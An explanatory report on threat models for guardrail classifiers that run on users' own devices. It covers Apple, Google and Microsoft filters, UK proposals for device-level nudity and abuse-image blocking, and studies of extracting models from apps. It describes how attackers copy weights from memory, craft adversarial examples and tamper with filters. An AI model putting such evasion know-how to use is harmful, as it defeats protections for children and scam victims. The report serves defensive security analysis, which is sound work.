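# Threat models for guardrail classifiers that run on the attacker's own hardware

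## What a guardrail classifier is, and what changes when it runs on the user's device

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of content and triggers a safety action when the score passes a threshold. The content can be a photo, a web page, a phone call or a request to a chatbot, and the action can be to block it, blur it, show a warning or flag it for a human reviewer. A cloud filter is a guardrail classifier that runs only on the provider's servers. An on-device classifier runs on the user's phone or computer, which also stores the classifier's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

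Moving the classifier onto the user's device lets whoever owns the device copy the model, study it offline, search for inputs it misjudges, or switch it off. How much this matters depends on the threat model, which states what the system protects and from whom, what the attacker can do, and what counts as failure.

### From content to action

The software first takes in content from the camera, a message or the screen and preprocesses it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, lists resizing and normalization, which brings pixel values to a common scale, as typical preprocessing routines. Resizing shrinks a large photo to the small fixed size that the model accepts, so the model receives less detail than a person sees. The model then gives the input a score, say between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match to the prohibited material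 in its training data. If the score reaches the threshold, the software carries out the action.

Text guardrails for chatbots follow the same pattern, using a language model to do the scoring. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), the approach was pioneered in 2023 by Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to check both prompts and replies against six categories of harm. A later system, Nemotron Safety Guard, has 13 critical risk categories and a "Needs Caution" label for cases that are not clearly safe or unsafe.

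Setting the threshold means trading off missed items against false alarms. Suppose a provider tests a photo classifier on 100 prohibited images and 10,000 innocent ones.

| Threshold | Prohibited images caught | Prohibited images missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 300 | 24% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 55 | 45 | 2 | 96% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier misses very few prohibited images, but about three in four alarms are false. At 0.95, nearly every alarm is correct, but the classifier misses almost half of the prohibited images. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once; that requires a better model. The tradeoff is worse when prohibited images are rarer. With only 10 among the same 10,000 innocent images, a threshold of 0.80 would catch about 8 and still raise 20 false alarms, so fewer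 than one in three alarms would be correct.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, was searching text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. If phones reported everyone whose text contained more than a certain number of these words, they would presumably report many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

An attacker can make this tradeoff even worse by altering prohibited items so that they score lower. The figure to ask for is the detection rate under attack, which is the share of prohibited items the classifier still catches after an attacker has altered them, at a stated false-alarm rate. If alterations reduce the number of images caught in the 0.80 row from 80 to 12, the detection rate under attack is 12% at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The false-alarm rate must be included because a provider could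 catch some of the missed images by lowering the threshold and accepting hundreds more false alarms.

### Why providers put classifiers on devices

Companies usually cite privacy as their public reason for running a classifier on the user's device. Apple's Communication Safety, for children's devices, blurs photos and videos that appear to contain nudity or, from iOS 27, gore and violence. Apple receives neither the images nor any indication that the classifier found something. Apple offers adults an optional counterpart, Sensitive Content Warning, which lets the user view the blurred image anyway. Google blurs nude images in its Messages app through SafetyCore, an Android service that does not send its results to Google, according to the company's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*.

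The privacy argument gets stronger as the classifier needs to see more. Phone agents are AI systems that operate apps for a user by reading the screen and tapping. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) object in *MobileGrail* that existing guardrails for these agents expose every screen to a remote server, including payments, messages and medical records. Their guardrail, which is small enough to run on the phone, cut fully successful attacks on one agent from 13 to 3 of 110 tasks and raised task completion from 48 to 58.

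End-to-end encryption gives the provider less choice about where to run a classifier. Only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys, so the server that relays the messages cannot read or classify them. Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) said that Instagram's nudity protection, which blurs nude images in direct messages, works in encrypted chats because it analyzes the images on the device. That advantage has since stopped applying to Instagram. Meta set May 8, 2026 as the date for ending encrypted direct messages there, and Gioino's *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026) reported that the change would give the company back the technical ability to scan them. Anyone reviewing an on-device classifier should check whether the original reason for running it on the device still holds.

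Speed matters too, and partly for the obvious reason that a local model needs no round trip to a server. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Scam Detection, which analyses suspicious calls on Pixel phones and the Samsung Galaxy S26 and warns the user while the call is still going on. (Google's *Use Scam Detection* cautions that the feature is not 100% accurate and that scammers keep changing tactics.)

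A local model can also catch a threat that no server has yet seen. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), the average malicious website exists for less than ten minutes, and some sites show security crawlers a different page from the one they show people. Chrome therefore runs a small language model on suspicious pages as the user sees them. Microsoft's Edge browser uses a local vision model, Scareware blocker, against full-screen scams. *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a scam imitating the police that 30% of the targeted users had seen before the first user report arrived. Microsoft found that the local model protected people hours or even days before new scams reached global blocklists, but gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate with that result.

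On-device models also keep working without a connection, as Huang and colleagues note, and they save the provider the cost of running every check on its own servers. The checks run on the user's hardware instead, which limits the size of the model. Microsoft turns its classifier on by default only on machines with more than 2 GB of memory and four processor cores, and Bawa and colleagues describe triggering Chrome's model sparingly and capping its use of the graphics processor. To reduce the guardrail's size, LoRA-Guard, a 2024 system covered in *Defensive M2S*, shares knowledge between the chatbot and its guardrail, so the guardrail adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters.

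Governments have started to demand on-device classifiers. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* said that existing nudity detection does not cover the camera, search or third-party messaging. It asked Apple and Google to block nudity across the whole device by default and to lift the block only after age assurance. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, on September 8, 2026, the responsible minister committed the government to a law requiring device-level protections. Such a law would change the security problem as well as the scale of deployment. A teenager who can remove a block only by passing an age check may have a reason to attack the classifier, whereas an adult who can tap "Show" on a blurred photo has little reason to.

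### Terms for attacks and protections

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access means knowing the model's structure and weights. This is valuable to an attacker because it lets them calculate the gradient, which shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel of an image would move the score. With only black-box access, the attacker has to try changes and see how the output responds.

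Definitions of "white-box" vary somewhat. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. The "gray-box" label can mislead when the attacker has copied a model from a phone, because computing a gradient doesn't require the training data.

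Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of a model, here from a device that stores or runs it. It turns an attacker's black-box access into white-box access. Encrypting the stored file is not enough to prevent extraction. Nayan, Guo and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2024), a survey of extraction from devices, that attackers count on the app eventually loading a readable copy into memory, because it could not use the model otherwise.

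An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a classifier misjudges it. In the invented test above, with a threshold of 0.80, a prohibited photo that scored 0.91 would trigger the action, but an altered version that scored 0.79 would not, even if a person saw no difference between the two. An adversarial example made for one model can also work against another, which is called transfer. This is why a copy on a phone can endanger a related model on a server.

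Tampering is a cruder attack that changes the classifier, its inputs or its verdict on the device. An attacker who can make an app ignore the classifier's score doesn't need to lower it.

Two technologies defend against extraction and tampering. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the main operating system should not be able to read or alter, and developers can place all or part of a model inside it. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware or the operating system about what software a device is running. A server can check this statement before relying on anything the device reports.

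### What a server keeps and a device gives up

A cloud filter has advantages that don't depend on the quality of its model. *Bugs in our Pockets* points out that a provider running a filter on a server doesn't have to publish the model, has far more computing power, and can compare content across large numbers of accounts, much as spam filters learn from millions of users' reports.

| What the provider holds | With a cloud filter | With a classifier wholly on the device | Does the device give it up? |
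|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The attacker sees outputs and can at best build an imitation | The attacker's own machine holds a copy | Yes, unless protections on the device hold |
| Threshold | The provider can hide it and change it without notice | It sits beside the model, and offline tests can reveal it | Yes |
| Logs of attempts | The provider can record queries and look for repeated probing | Offline tests leave the provider no record | Yes |
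| Power to close accounts | The provider can link a violation to an account and close it | The provider still controls accounts but may never learn of the violation | In part |
| Immediate updates | One change on the server protects every user | Each device has to install the change, and an attacker can keep the old version | Largely |
| Comparison across accounts | The provider can spot the same material in many places | The classifier has only one user's content | Yes |

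A provider that promises not to learn how its classifier responds to a user's photos cannot easily keep logs that would reveal an attacker testing it. If Apple gets no indication that its classifier reacted to a child's photo, it also gets none that somebody has run ten thousand test images through it.

Providers can still close accounts, but they have less evidence to act on. Meta removes the accounts of people it finds engaging in sextortion and tries to stop them from opening new ones, but in an encrypted chat it sees an image only if somebody reports it. Otherwise it relies on signals from the account's behaviour. Apple may act against a sender's account after a child reports nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call. Neither company receives such a report when an attacker experiments alone on a spare phone.

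Updates differ mainly in speed. Microsoft's *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker* reports that SmartScreen, the company's online checking service, protects users worldwide within minutes of an abusive site being detected. New weights for a local model must arrive through software updates, and *Bugs in our Pockets* suggests that a contested filter may need new weights daily, as email spam filters do. Meanwhile, the attacker can keep studying the old copy, which may closely resemble its replacement.

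A provider can keep some of these advantages by leaving part of the decision on the server. Chrome's local model only extracts signals from a page, such as its apparent intent, and Google's Safe Browsing service combines them with other information about the site to reach a verdict. This requires sending the signals off the device, which Chrome does only for users who have opted in to its Enhanced Protection mode.

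Security engineers have long held that a system should not depend on the secrecy of something handed to its opponent. *Bugs in our Pockets* traces this rule to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 and to Claude Shannon's later advice to assume that "the enemy knows the system". In 1975 the computer scientists Jerry Saltzer and Mike Schroeder made open design one of their eight principles for protection mechanisms. The opponent may be someone other than the person the classifier protects. A scammer, for example, can install Edge and get the same local model as a victim.

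The rule suits classifiers less well than ciphers. A cipher's design can be public because its secrecy depends only on a key, which the owner keeps private and can replace. A classifier has no equivalent of the key, because the weights are the mechanism, and anyone who can run them can find out in advance whether an altered image will pass. The provider can't rely on a mathematical guarantee either. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. It is therefore prudent to assume that the attacker already has a copy of an on-device guardrail, and to judge the guardrail by its accuracy against that attacker.

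## Deciding who the attacker is and what they want

If an attacker may already have a copy of the classifier, the next question is what they would do with it. Some would not use it at all. A teenager who wants to turn off a nudity filter and a scammer who wants to put a fake police warning on a stranger's screen are both attackers, but a protection that stops the scammer may be useless against the teenager.

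A threat model starts with the action the filter takes and the person it is meant to protect. It then lists who would gain if the action failed or happened when it shouldn't. For each of these people, it records their goal, their access, their easiest route and the outcome that counts as failure. The easiest route deserves the most attention, because a year of work protecting a model's weights can gain a provider very little if a settings menu still turns the filter off.

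| Attacker | Goal | Access | Cheapest route | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Escape the filter on their own device | The whole device, for as long as they like | A setting, an app the filter doesn't cover, or another device | The device shows, records or sends content it should have blocked |
| Outside evader | Get prohibited content past the filter on other people's devices | Their own copy of the classifier, but only the ability to send content to the victim | Trying variations on their own device until one passes | The victim gets the content with no block or warning |
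| False-flagger | Make the filter act against innocent content | Their own copy, and a way to get content in front of the target's filter | Finding innocent content that the filter already misjudges | The filter blocks or reports something innocent |
| Copier | Get the model, or the information in it | A device they bought or an app they downloaded | Reading the stored file, or the copy in memory while the app runs | A working copy, or confidential facts about the training data, leaves the device |

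### Why the owner may not need to fool the model

Device owners have more access to the classifier than anyone else, but they often don't need it because they can switch the classifier off in seconds. To beat a photo classifier with an adversarial example, someone has to obtain the model, work out how its score responds to changes in the image, alter the image and check that it passes. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Russell of Liverpool telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that screening software already on iPhones could be activated only through the parental controls. Apple has since changed the default. According to Bergmann's *Großbritannien* (2026), iOS 27 automatically turns on Communication Safety for every account belonging to someone under 18.

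A better default still leaves the gaps in coverage that the UK government listed, such as third-party messaging. An owner who encounters a filter in one app can switch to another, and making the classifier more accurate would not prevent that.

An adversarial example may also not suit the owner's goal, because someone has to alter the image before the filter scores it. When a stranger sends the owner a photo, the filter scores it before the owner can change it, and when the filter scores live video from a camera, there is no file to change. An owner who wants to view or film something therefore has to avoid the filter or interfere with the software around it. An owner who wants to send an existing image could alter it first, but could also use an app that the filter doesn't cover.

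Some owners aren't attackers. An adult who taps "Show" on a photo that Apple's optional warning has blurred is using the feature as Apple intended. If the filter is compulsory, the threat model should include how many devices are bypassed as well as how many images get through. An engineer who spends a week disabling the filter on one phone does little damage to the scheme, but the scheme may fail if the engineer packages the trick so that anybody can use it in a minute. A usable definition of failure might therefore be that more than a stated share of owners can bypass the filter with a stated amount of effort.

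### Attackers who start with a device of their own

The outside evader buys the same phone or installs the same browser as the victim, and can study that copy without limit. The evader can reach the victim's device only by sending a message, publishing a page or placing a call. To tamper with the victim's classifier, the evader would first have to break into the device, and an attacker who could do that would have less need to get past a content filter. A scammer's easiest method is probably trial and error, rewording a page until their own browser stops warning about it. White-box access becomes useful when trial and error fails, or when the scammer needs a large supply of pages that pass. A page that gets past one copy of the model can also get past every other copy of the same version, so defenders should measure the detection rate under attack.

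An attacker who causes false flags might want to get a rival's shop blocked, embarrass somebody, or send human reviewers so many false alarms that the provider raises the threshold. The harm depends almost entirely on what the filter does with flagged content. The target only has to tap through a warning if the filter blurs content, but an innocent person may have to explain themselves to the police if it reports people.

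Reporting systems create a lot of unnecessary work even when nobody is attacking them. According to Bergmann, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that almost half of the roughly 206,000 tips forwarded from the United States in 2024 had no relevance under criminal law. This suggests that investigators would have little capacity to handle deliberate false flags, though the figure isn't the false-alarm rate of any one classifier and can't be applied to a filter on a phone.

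Copying a model doesn't by itself expose any user to prohibited content. The copier may be a competitor who wants the weights without paying for them, or someone curious about what was in the training data. If the classifier was trained on illegal images, the provider would have to decide in advance whether to tolerate any leak of information about them. The threat model should list copying twice, once as a goal in itself and once as a step that helps the outside evader and the false-flagger. A reviewer should keep the two entries separate, because a provider may worry far more about losing its intellectual property than about what an evader does with the copy.

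### How much a copy of the model is worth

In their survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues classify attackers by the part of the system they can reach:

- An input-level adversary controls the data given to the model but leaves the model and the device unchanged.
- A model-level adversary has access to the stored model and can copy it or alter its weights.
- An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the device while it loads and runs the model, for example by reading its memory.

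One person can be at different levels on different devices. An outside evader may be at all three levels on the phone they bought, but is normally only an input-level adversary on the victim's phone.

Huang and colleagues consider attacker control of the inputs a strong and less practical assumption, because users normally decide what goes into a model on their phone. In one of their examples, an app checks a person's photo of their own skin for melanoma, and a distant attacker has no obvious way to alter the photo. They think model-level attacks are often more practical, because developers ship the model to every user and an attacker can take apart their own copy. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own equipment but much harder against someone else's running phone.

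From this they argue that access to a local model does not automatically make the system exploitable. The attacker may have the weights but no way to deliver an altered input. Changing the model precisely without being noticed is also difficult. Custom encryption or an unusual AI framework may prevent the attacker from recovering a complete, reusable model. For adversarial examples, Huang and colleagues judge that altering the inputs or repackaging the app is impractical and detectable once the system is on users' devices.

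That reasoning fits an app whose user is the victim, but it fits the owner badly, because the owner is the user and controls the inputs that Huang and colleagues expect to be out of the attacker's reach. Nobody else is there to notice a repackaged app. Their survey also describes altering weights as difficult partly because the attacker must keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs, but an owner who wants the filter gone has no reason to care about its accuracy. Access to the model still doesn't decide the outcome for the owner, because the owner may never need the model.

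The outside evader faces a smaller obstacle because many guardrails exist to judge material from strangers. Anyone who can message the victim or get them to open a page can choose what the classifier receives. A messaging service may still compress the altered image on the way, the victim may have a newer version of the classifier, and in Chrome's case a server makes the final decision. A filter on the camera is harder to reach, because a distant attacker would have to control the scene or persuade the person holding the phone.

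Writing the attack as a chain of conditions shows which protections matter. Suppose, for illustration, that an evader has a 90% chance of obtaining the model, an 80% chance of then making an image that passes on their own copy, and a 50% chance that this image still passes after delivery. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Obtaining the model meets only the first condition. But the evader can make another image after a failure, and the provider has no record of tests run on the evader's own phone, so the 36% chance for one attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. An owner who can switch to an app the classifier doesn't cover doesn't have to meet any of these conditions.

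A false-flagger has the same delivery path as an evader but also needs the filter's action to hurt somebody, so Huang and colleagues' argument is strongest for filters that only blur. The argument is less reassuring about a copier, who wants only the model. Encryption may slow the copier down, but the copier works on their own device, where Huang and colleagues consider execution-level attacks practical. How often extraction succeeds would have to be measured.

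### The UK plan for children's devices

The likely attacker depends on whom a filter covers, as the UK's 2026 proposals show. On June 8 the government gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's phones and tablets, and threatened fines and possibly criminal liability for executives. A minister told the House of Commons that the protection would be built into the operating system and cover the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing, according to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety*.

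The companies made changes, but Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament on September 8 that the changes did not go far enough. At that point, neither company blocked users from taking or sending nude images across the whole device, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, citing a Bloomberg report. Nandy also said the government would reconsider whether its promised law was necessary if the companies acted first. Officials had been told to start drafting the law, but there was no timetable, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works*.

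The UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* sets out the principles for the law. They keep the earlier demand for a filter that is on by default and can be lifted only when an adult passes an age check. Under these principles, parents should not have to take active steps, and it must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, including in third-party apps.

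Supporters mostly have in mind an offender who never touches the phone. The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work against organized crime, argued that device restrictions could prevent some of the most serious online abuse by stopping the images from being created. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’*, Ngaire Alexander, who runs the British charity's reporting hotline, described people outside the home who coerce children into filming themselves. The government's press release puts the share of 2024 abuse reports that contained such self-generated content at 91%. (Nandy gave the Commons a broader version, that 91% of the images were self-generated, and Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record, marks a correction to that passage.)

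The offender is an outsider, but the child would have to get around the filter. The threat model therefore needs to cover two kinds of child as the device's owner. A curious child may give up when the filter becomes a nuisance, but a child who is being blackmailed and instructed by an adult is unlikely to. Neither is likely to compute gradients. Their easiest way around the filter is to use a device or account that the software treats as an adult's.

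In June a minister told the Lords that a parent who passes on a phone need only reset it to turn the protection on (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the parent had verified their age and forgot the reset, the child might receive a phone with the filter off. Relying on a reset is hard to reconcile with the September principle that parents should not have to take active steps, unless the final design includes another way to detect that the user has changed.

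The age check may therefore matter more to security than the classifier does. Members of the Lords had already considered children's ability to evade such checks. A UK Parliament amendment paper includes a proposal about the supply of virtual private networks to children, because these networks disguise where a connection comes from and can help children get past age checks on websites. The plan would also affect adults, according to ISPreview's *Government look to impose mandatory age verification on UK Smartphones* (2026). An adult who refuses on principle to prove their age would have a motive to remove the filter without wanting anything illegal.

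"Impossible" is also a poor standard, because a single child with a borrowed phone would violate it. A provider could test something narrower, such as the share of nude images the filter blocks on an unmodified phone and the share of 15-year-olds who can get around it in an afternoon. The UK government's June announcement quoted the chairman of SafeToNet, a British company, calling its HarmBlock software "tamperproof", but included no test results or details of whose tampering the software had withstood.

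### The proposal for every device

In November a cross-party group led by the Conservative peer John Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips, a former safeguarding minister, asked for a broader filter that would detect child sexual abuse images on every smartphone and tablet, whatever the user's age. Bergmann reports that it would obscure images before they appeared on the screen, cover AI-generated material, and prevent people from creating or livestreaming abuse. Phones already sold would receive it in a compulsory update.

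| | Children's devices (September) | All devices (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Content to block | Nude images | Child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones |
| Owner most likely to attack it | A child, sometimes under pressure, or an adult who won't verify their age | An adult who seeks out abuse images |
| Permitted way to lift it | An adult age check | None proposed |
| Likely cheapest route | A device or account treated as an adult's | A device outside the rules |
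| Reason to study the model | Weak | Stronger, especially if no uncovered device will do |

The adult owner is a much more capable attacker who can buy a spare phone, experiment for months, pay for help and share what works. Fear of prison gives them a reason to be careful, and they can't avoid the effort by passing an age check. Nash told the Lords in March that estimates put the number of offenders in the UK at well over half a million. Even if very few have technical skill, the rest could use one person's method.

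Nash's earlier drafting set a very high standard for resisting such people. Amendment 239A to the Crime and Policing Bill, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, would have required "tamper-proof system software which is highly effective" at preventing people from recording, transmitting or viewing abuse images. A version in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill also used "tamper-proof". Amendment 239A defines abuse images, relevant devices and suppliers, but neither "tamper-proof" nor "highly effective". A manufacturer could therefore claim to comply because a child can't turn the software off, while a court might expect it to withstand an engineer with a laboratory. Nash's stated aim, to "effectively hamper" the trade in these images, is more modest and probably more achievable.

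The amendment applied to smartphones and tablets supplied for use in the UK, and ministers could add other devices later. Until they did, an offender could use a laptop instead. The filter might still deter people who come across abuse images casually, or interrupt a livestream filmed on a phone that has the filter. The threat model should list these as separate goals, each with its own test, because a filter could achieve them and still fail against determined offenders.

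Nash described the remaining problem as reaching 99% accuracy with under 1% false positives. Neither figure measures how well the classifier detects images that an attacker has altered. Even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly block 100 photos on a phone with 10,000 innocent ones. Nash acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to tell a 16- or 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and suggested that the government might begin with a lower age.

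The amendment's privacy clause also changes the threat model, because it would have barred the software from sending any data off the device or identifying the user. A false-flagger could then get a picture blocked but couldn't use the filter to have somebody reported. The provider, however, would lose evidence of attacks. Read literally, the clause might even prevent the filter from reporting that the owner had disabled it.

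The case for covering adults is that the harm is large and existing law acts too late. Nash argued that platforms can remove material only after somebody has seen it, and that viewers watch livestreams as the abuse happens. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed more than 312,000 reports of abuse material in 2025, by Bergmann's account, and counted about 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before. Before the November campaign, the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) had already recommended nudity blocking on children's devices and that the government consider compulsory blocking of abuse images on all devices.

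Privacy critics object to the whole approach. In the statement *BBC* (2026), Jack Coulson, head of advocacy at the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, called the software "experimental AI spyware". He warned that it would censor innocent family photos, that technology companies might train commercial models on private images, and that a government could later repurpose it for wider surveillance. He would prefer better-resourced policing. A privacy clause like Nash's would address the worry about training if companies obeyed it. The worry about false alarms remains, since Bergmann found that the November proposals did not settle how reliable detection must be or what should happen after a mistake. The worry about repurposing also remains, because new weights could make the same software block something else without any data leaving the phone. For users who share that concern,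 the threat model also needs to include whoever controls the updates.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Nash withdrew Amendment 239A on March 2 after a minister promised further work, and now plans to propose the filter as an amendment to a national security bill if the government doesn't adopt it. *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (Lynch, 2026) reported on December 1 that Nandy had confirmed that the government was considering a requirement for all smartphones. About 50 Labour MPs reportedly favour device-level blocking. If ministers adopt the requirement, manufacturers will have to plan for adult owners with the time and motive to extract the model.

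## Finding out whether the model can be copied off the device

A phone's owner can spend months trying to copy a classifier off it, and the provider will never learn of the failed attempts. Researchers have studied how likely such attempts are to succeed since 2018. They have counted how many apps leave their models readable, tried to recover encrypted models, and checked whether others can reproduce published attacks. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary Android apps that recognize faces or read bank cards, so a reviewer has to judge how far it applies to a guardrail classifier.

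### Why encrypting the file helps only until the model runs

File encryption protects only the stored copy of a model, because the app has to load readable weights into memory before it can score anything. A person with full control of the phone can look for the weights there.

Encryption protects an on-device classifier less well than it protects messages. With messages, the sender and recipient are on the same side and the eavesdropper has no key. Here the recipient may be the attacker, and their device must be able to use the key for the classifier to work. Nayan and colleagues note that some developers have weakened the protection further by packing the key or licence into the same app as the encrypted model.

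Downloading the model for each use, so that it is never saved to storage, has the same weakness. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) treats both measures as hiding the file but not the running model. Its researchers did not have to look in memory, though, because they recovered the model in Google's SafetyCore from storage.

Two methods could in principle stop an attacker from copying a readable model off the device. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, so no readable copy would exist. Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real apps. The other is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

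Ordinary file encryption is still worth having because it adds so little delay. On a Google Pixel 6, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. Encryption also defeats anyone who collects models by scanning thousands of apps automatically, since each encrypted model takes individual work. It is less of an obstacle to someone who wants one particular guardrail and is prepared to spend a month on it.

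### The study of 46,753 apps

The best-known measurement is now several years old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese app stores. They used a program to search each app for model files and the software frameworks that run them, and identified 1,468 apps with on-device models.

To find out which models were encrypted, the researchers measured how random each file looked, on a scale with a maximum of 8. Encrypted files scored almost exactly 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) did not protect their models at all. Of the 6,522 individual model files, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected.

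That left 866 apps with protected models. The researchers picked 82 of them, installed them on their own phones and looked for decrypted models in memory. Only 29 of the apps ran a model, partly because many of the others first required a regional phone number or a local bank account. The researchers recovered models from 18 of the 29. They report this as 66%, though 18 of 29 is 62%.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how many encrypted models an attacker could copy. Sun and colleagues favoured popular models and apps that looked easy to work with, and allowed about two hours for each. The success rate across all 82 apps was 22%, but the protection in most of the remaining apps was never tested. They also kept the method simple on purpose, to find out what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do. Someone with more skill or patience would presumably do better.

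Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle, and the researchers still found readable models in memory. The developer of a malware detector, which is closer to a guardrail, left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand input features the model expected, presumably reasoning that nobody could use the model without knowing what to feed it. The researchers recovered that list too.

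The 18 recovered models affected 347 apps because many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers. Sun and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the encrypted files and found the same files, with the same protection, in many apps. Eleven of the recovered models came from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and accounted for 186 apps. One of them, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. The researchers did not break into all 347 apps, but someone who copied a model from one app would also have the model used in every other app that shared it. The 347 apps are about two in five of those that had tried to protect their models.

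When a guardrail classifier is built into an operating system, every phone running the same version may hold the same classifier, in which case copying it from one phone exposes them all.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors about their findings, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for hardware that could do so.

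### Earlier and later counts

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, examined 16,500 of the most popular free apps on Google Play. They found 211 that used deep learning and checked how well 120 models were protected. Developers had encrypted 23 of these models (19%) and obfuscated another 24 by removing meaningful names, which makes a model harder to understand but doesn't stop it from running. The other 73 had neither protection.

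Most of the difference between the earlier study's 19% and the 59% of apps that protected their models in the later study comes from the choice of app stores, rather than from rapid improvement. On Google Play alone, Sun and colleagues found that 26% of apps with on-device models protected them and that 23% of unique models were protected, which is close to the earlier figure. Xu and colleagues probably also understated protection somewhat, because they could extract models from only 71 of the 211 apps, and some of the rest may have hidden theirs well.

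For their 2024 survey, Nayan and colleagues repeated the file scan on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. They obtained 16,500 models, or about 3,000 after removing duplicates. They could read 49% of all the models, and 34% of the unique ones, straight from the package. The readable share rose over the period, although developers had more protections to choose from and more warnings about the risk.

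Operating systems have had much less scrutiny than apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's software for phones, tablets, computers and televisions, and found readable weights in 368. The 1,137 items include copies of the same model from different devices and a few files from an old version of iOS. The count of 368 is approximate and rests partly on weak evidence, since 43 of the 281 weight files that passed the test for readable numbers did so on samples in which every value was the same. The remaining 769 items were not necessarily encrypted, because the automatic test recognized only certain formats.

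Apple keeps the models that come with the operating system on a sealed part of the device's storage. The seal is meant to prevent changes but doesn't stop anyone from reading the files. Many of the files in the census came from system images that Apple distributes publicly, so an attacker might not need the phone to copy them.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Share they could read without breaking encryption |
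|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 120 models from Google Play apps, 2018 | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with on-device models | 41% of apps, 65% of model files |
| Nayan and colleagues | 16,500 models from Android apps, 2020 onwards | 49% of all models, 34% of unique ones |
| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software | 32% |

The rows count different things, so they do not form a trend. They do show that a reviewer cannot safely assume a large company or a popular app has encrypted its model. The reviewer can find out whether a particular classifier is encrypted by having someone examine the shipped files.

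### Four ways to extract a model, and how well they work for other people

Nayan and colleagues sort extraction attacks by where the attacker gets the information:

- App-based attacks take the model from the app's installation package.
- Device-based attacks take it from the device's memory while the app is running.
- Communication-based attacks work it out from traffic between parts of the hardware, or from side effects such as timing, power use and electromagnetic signals.
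- Model-based attacks send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train an imitation on them.

An app-based or device-based attack can give the attacker the original weights. A communication-based attack may reveal only part of the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, describes one such attack that identified a model's architecture with 97% accuracy from timings on a phone's graphics processor, even when the names of the operations were hidden. The attacker would still need the weights to have a working copy. A model-based attack produces a substitute that may disagree with the original in the borderline cases an evader cares about.

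Nayan and colleagues tested how much of this works outside the original laboratories by giving two graduate students up to a week to get each project in their survey running. The students succeeded with 8 of the 25 attacks and 16 of the 25 defences. They could not run the other 17 attacks, in 15 cases because there was no public code.

They then tried representative attacks on models from real apps. The app-based scan worked and produced the 49% figure. For the device-based attack, they used the same program as Sun and colleagues, which could handle only two model formats. Their large collection contained only 27 unique encrypted models in those formats. They tried ten at random and recovered no complete, useful model. A communication-based attack reproduced its published results but failed on real models, and another supported only four outdated types of hardware. The model-based attack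 reached 92% to 94% accuracy in its original experimental setting, but none of the eight real models in the right format would load.

The defences had similar trouble. File encryption was quick and practical, but only until the app loaded the model. A system that splits the work between a TEE and the graphics processor matched its published results on the models from its own paper, but only after a lot of manual preparation, and the team couldn't test it on the models they had collected. Two other defences give misleading answers to people who appear to be training an imitation. They reduced the legitimate model's accuracy by less than 1% in the original tests, but stopped with errors when the team tried other models.

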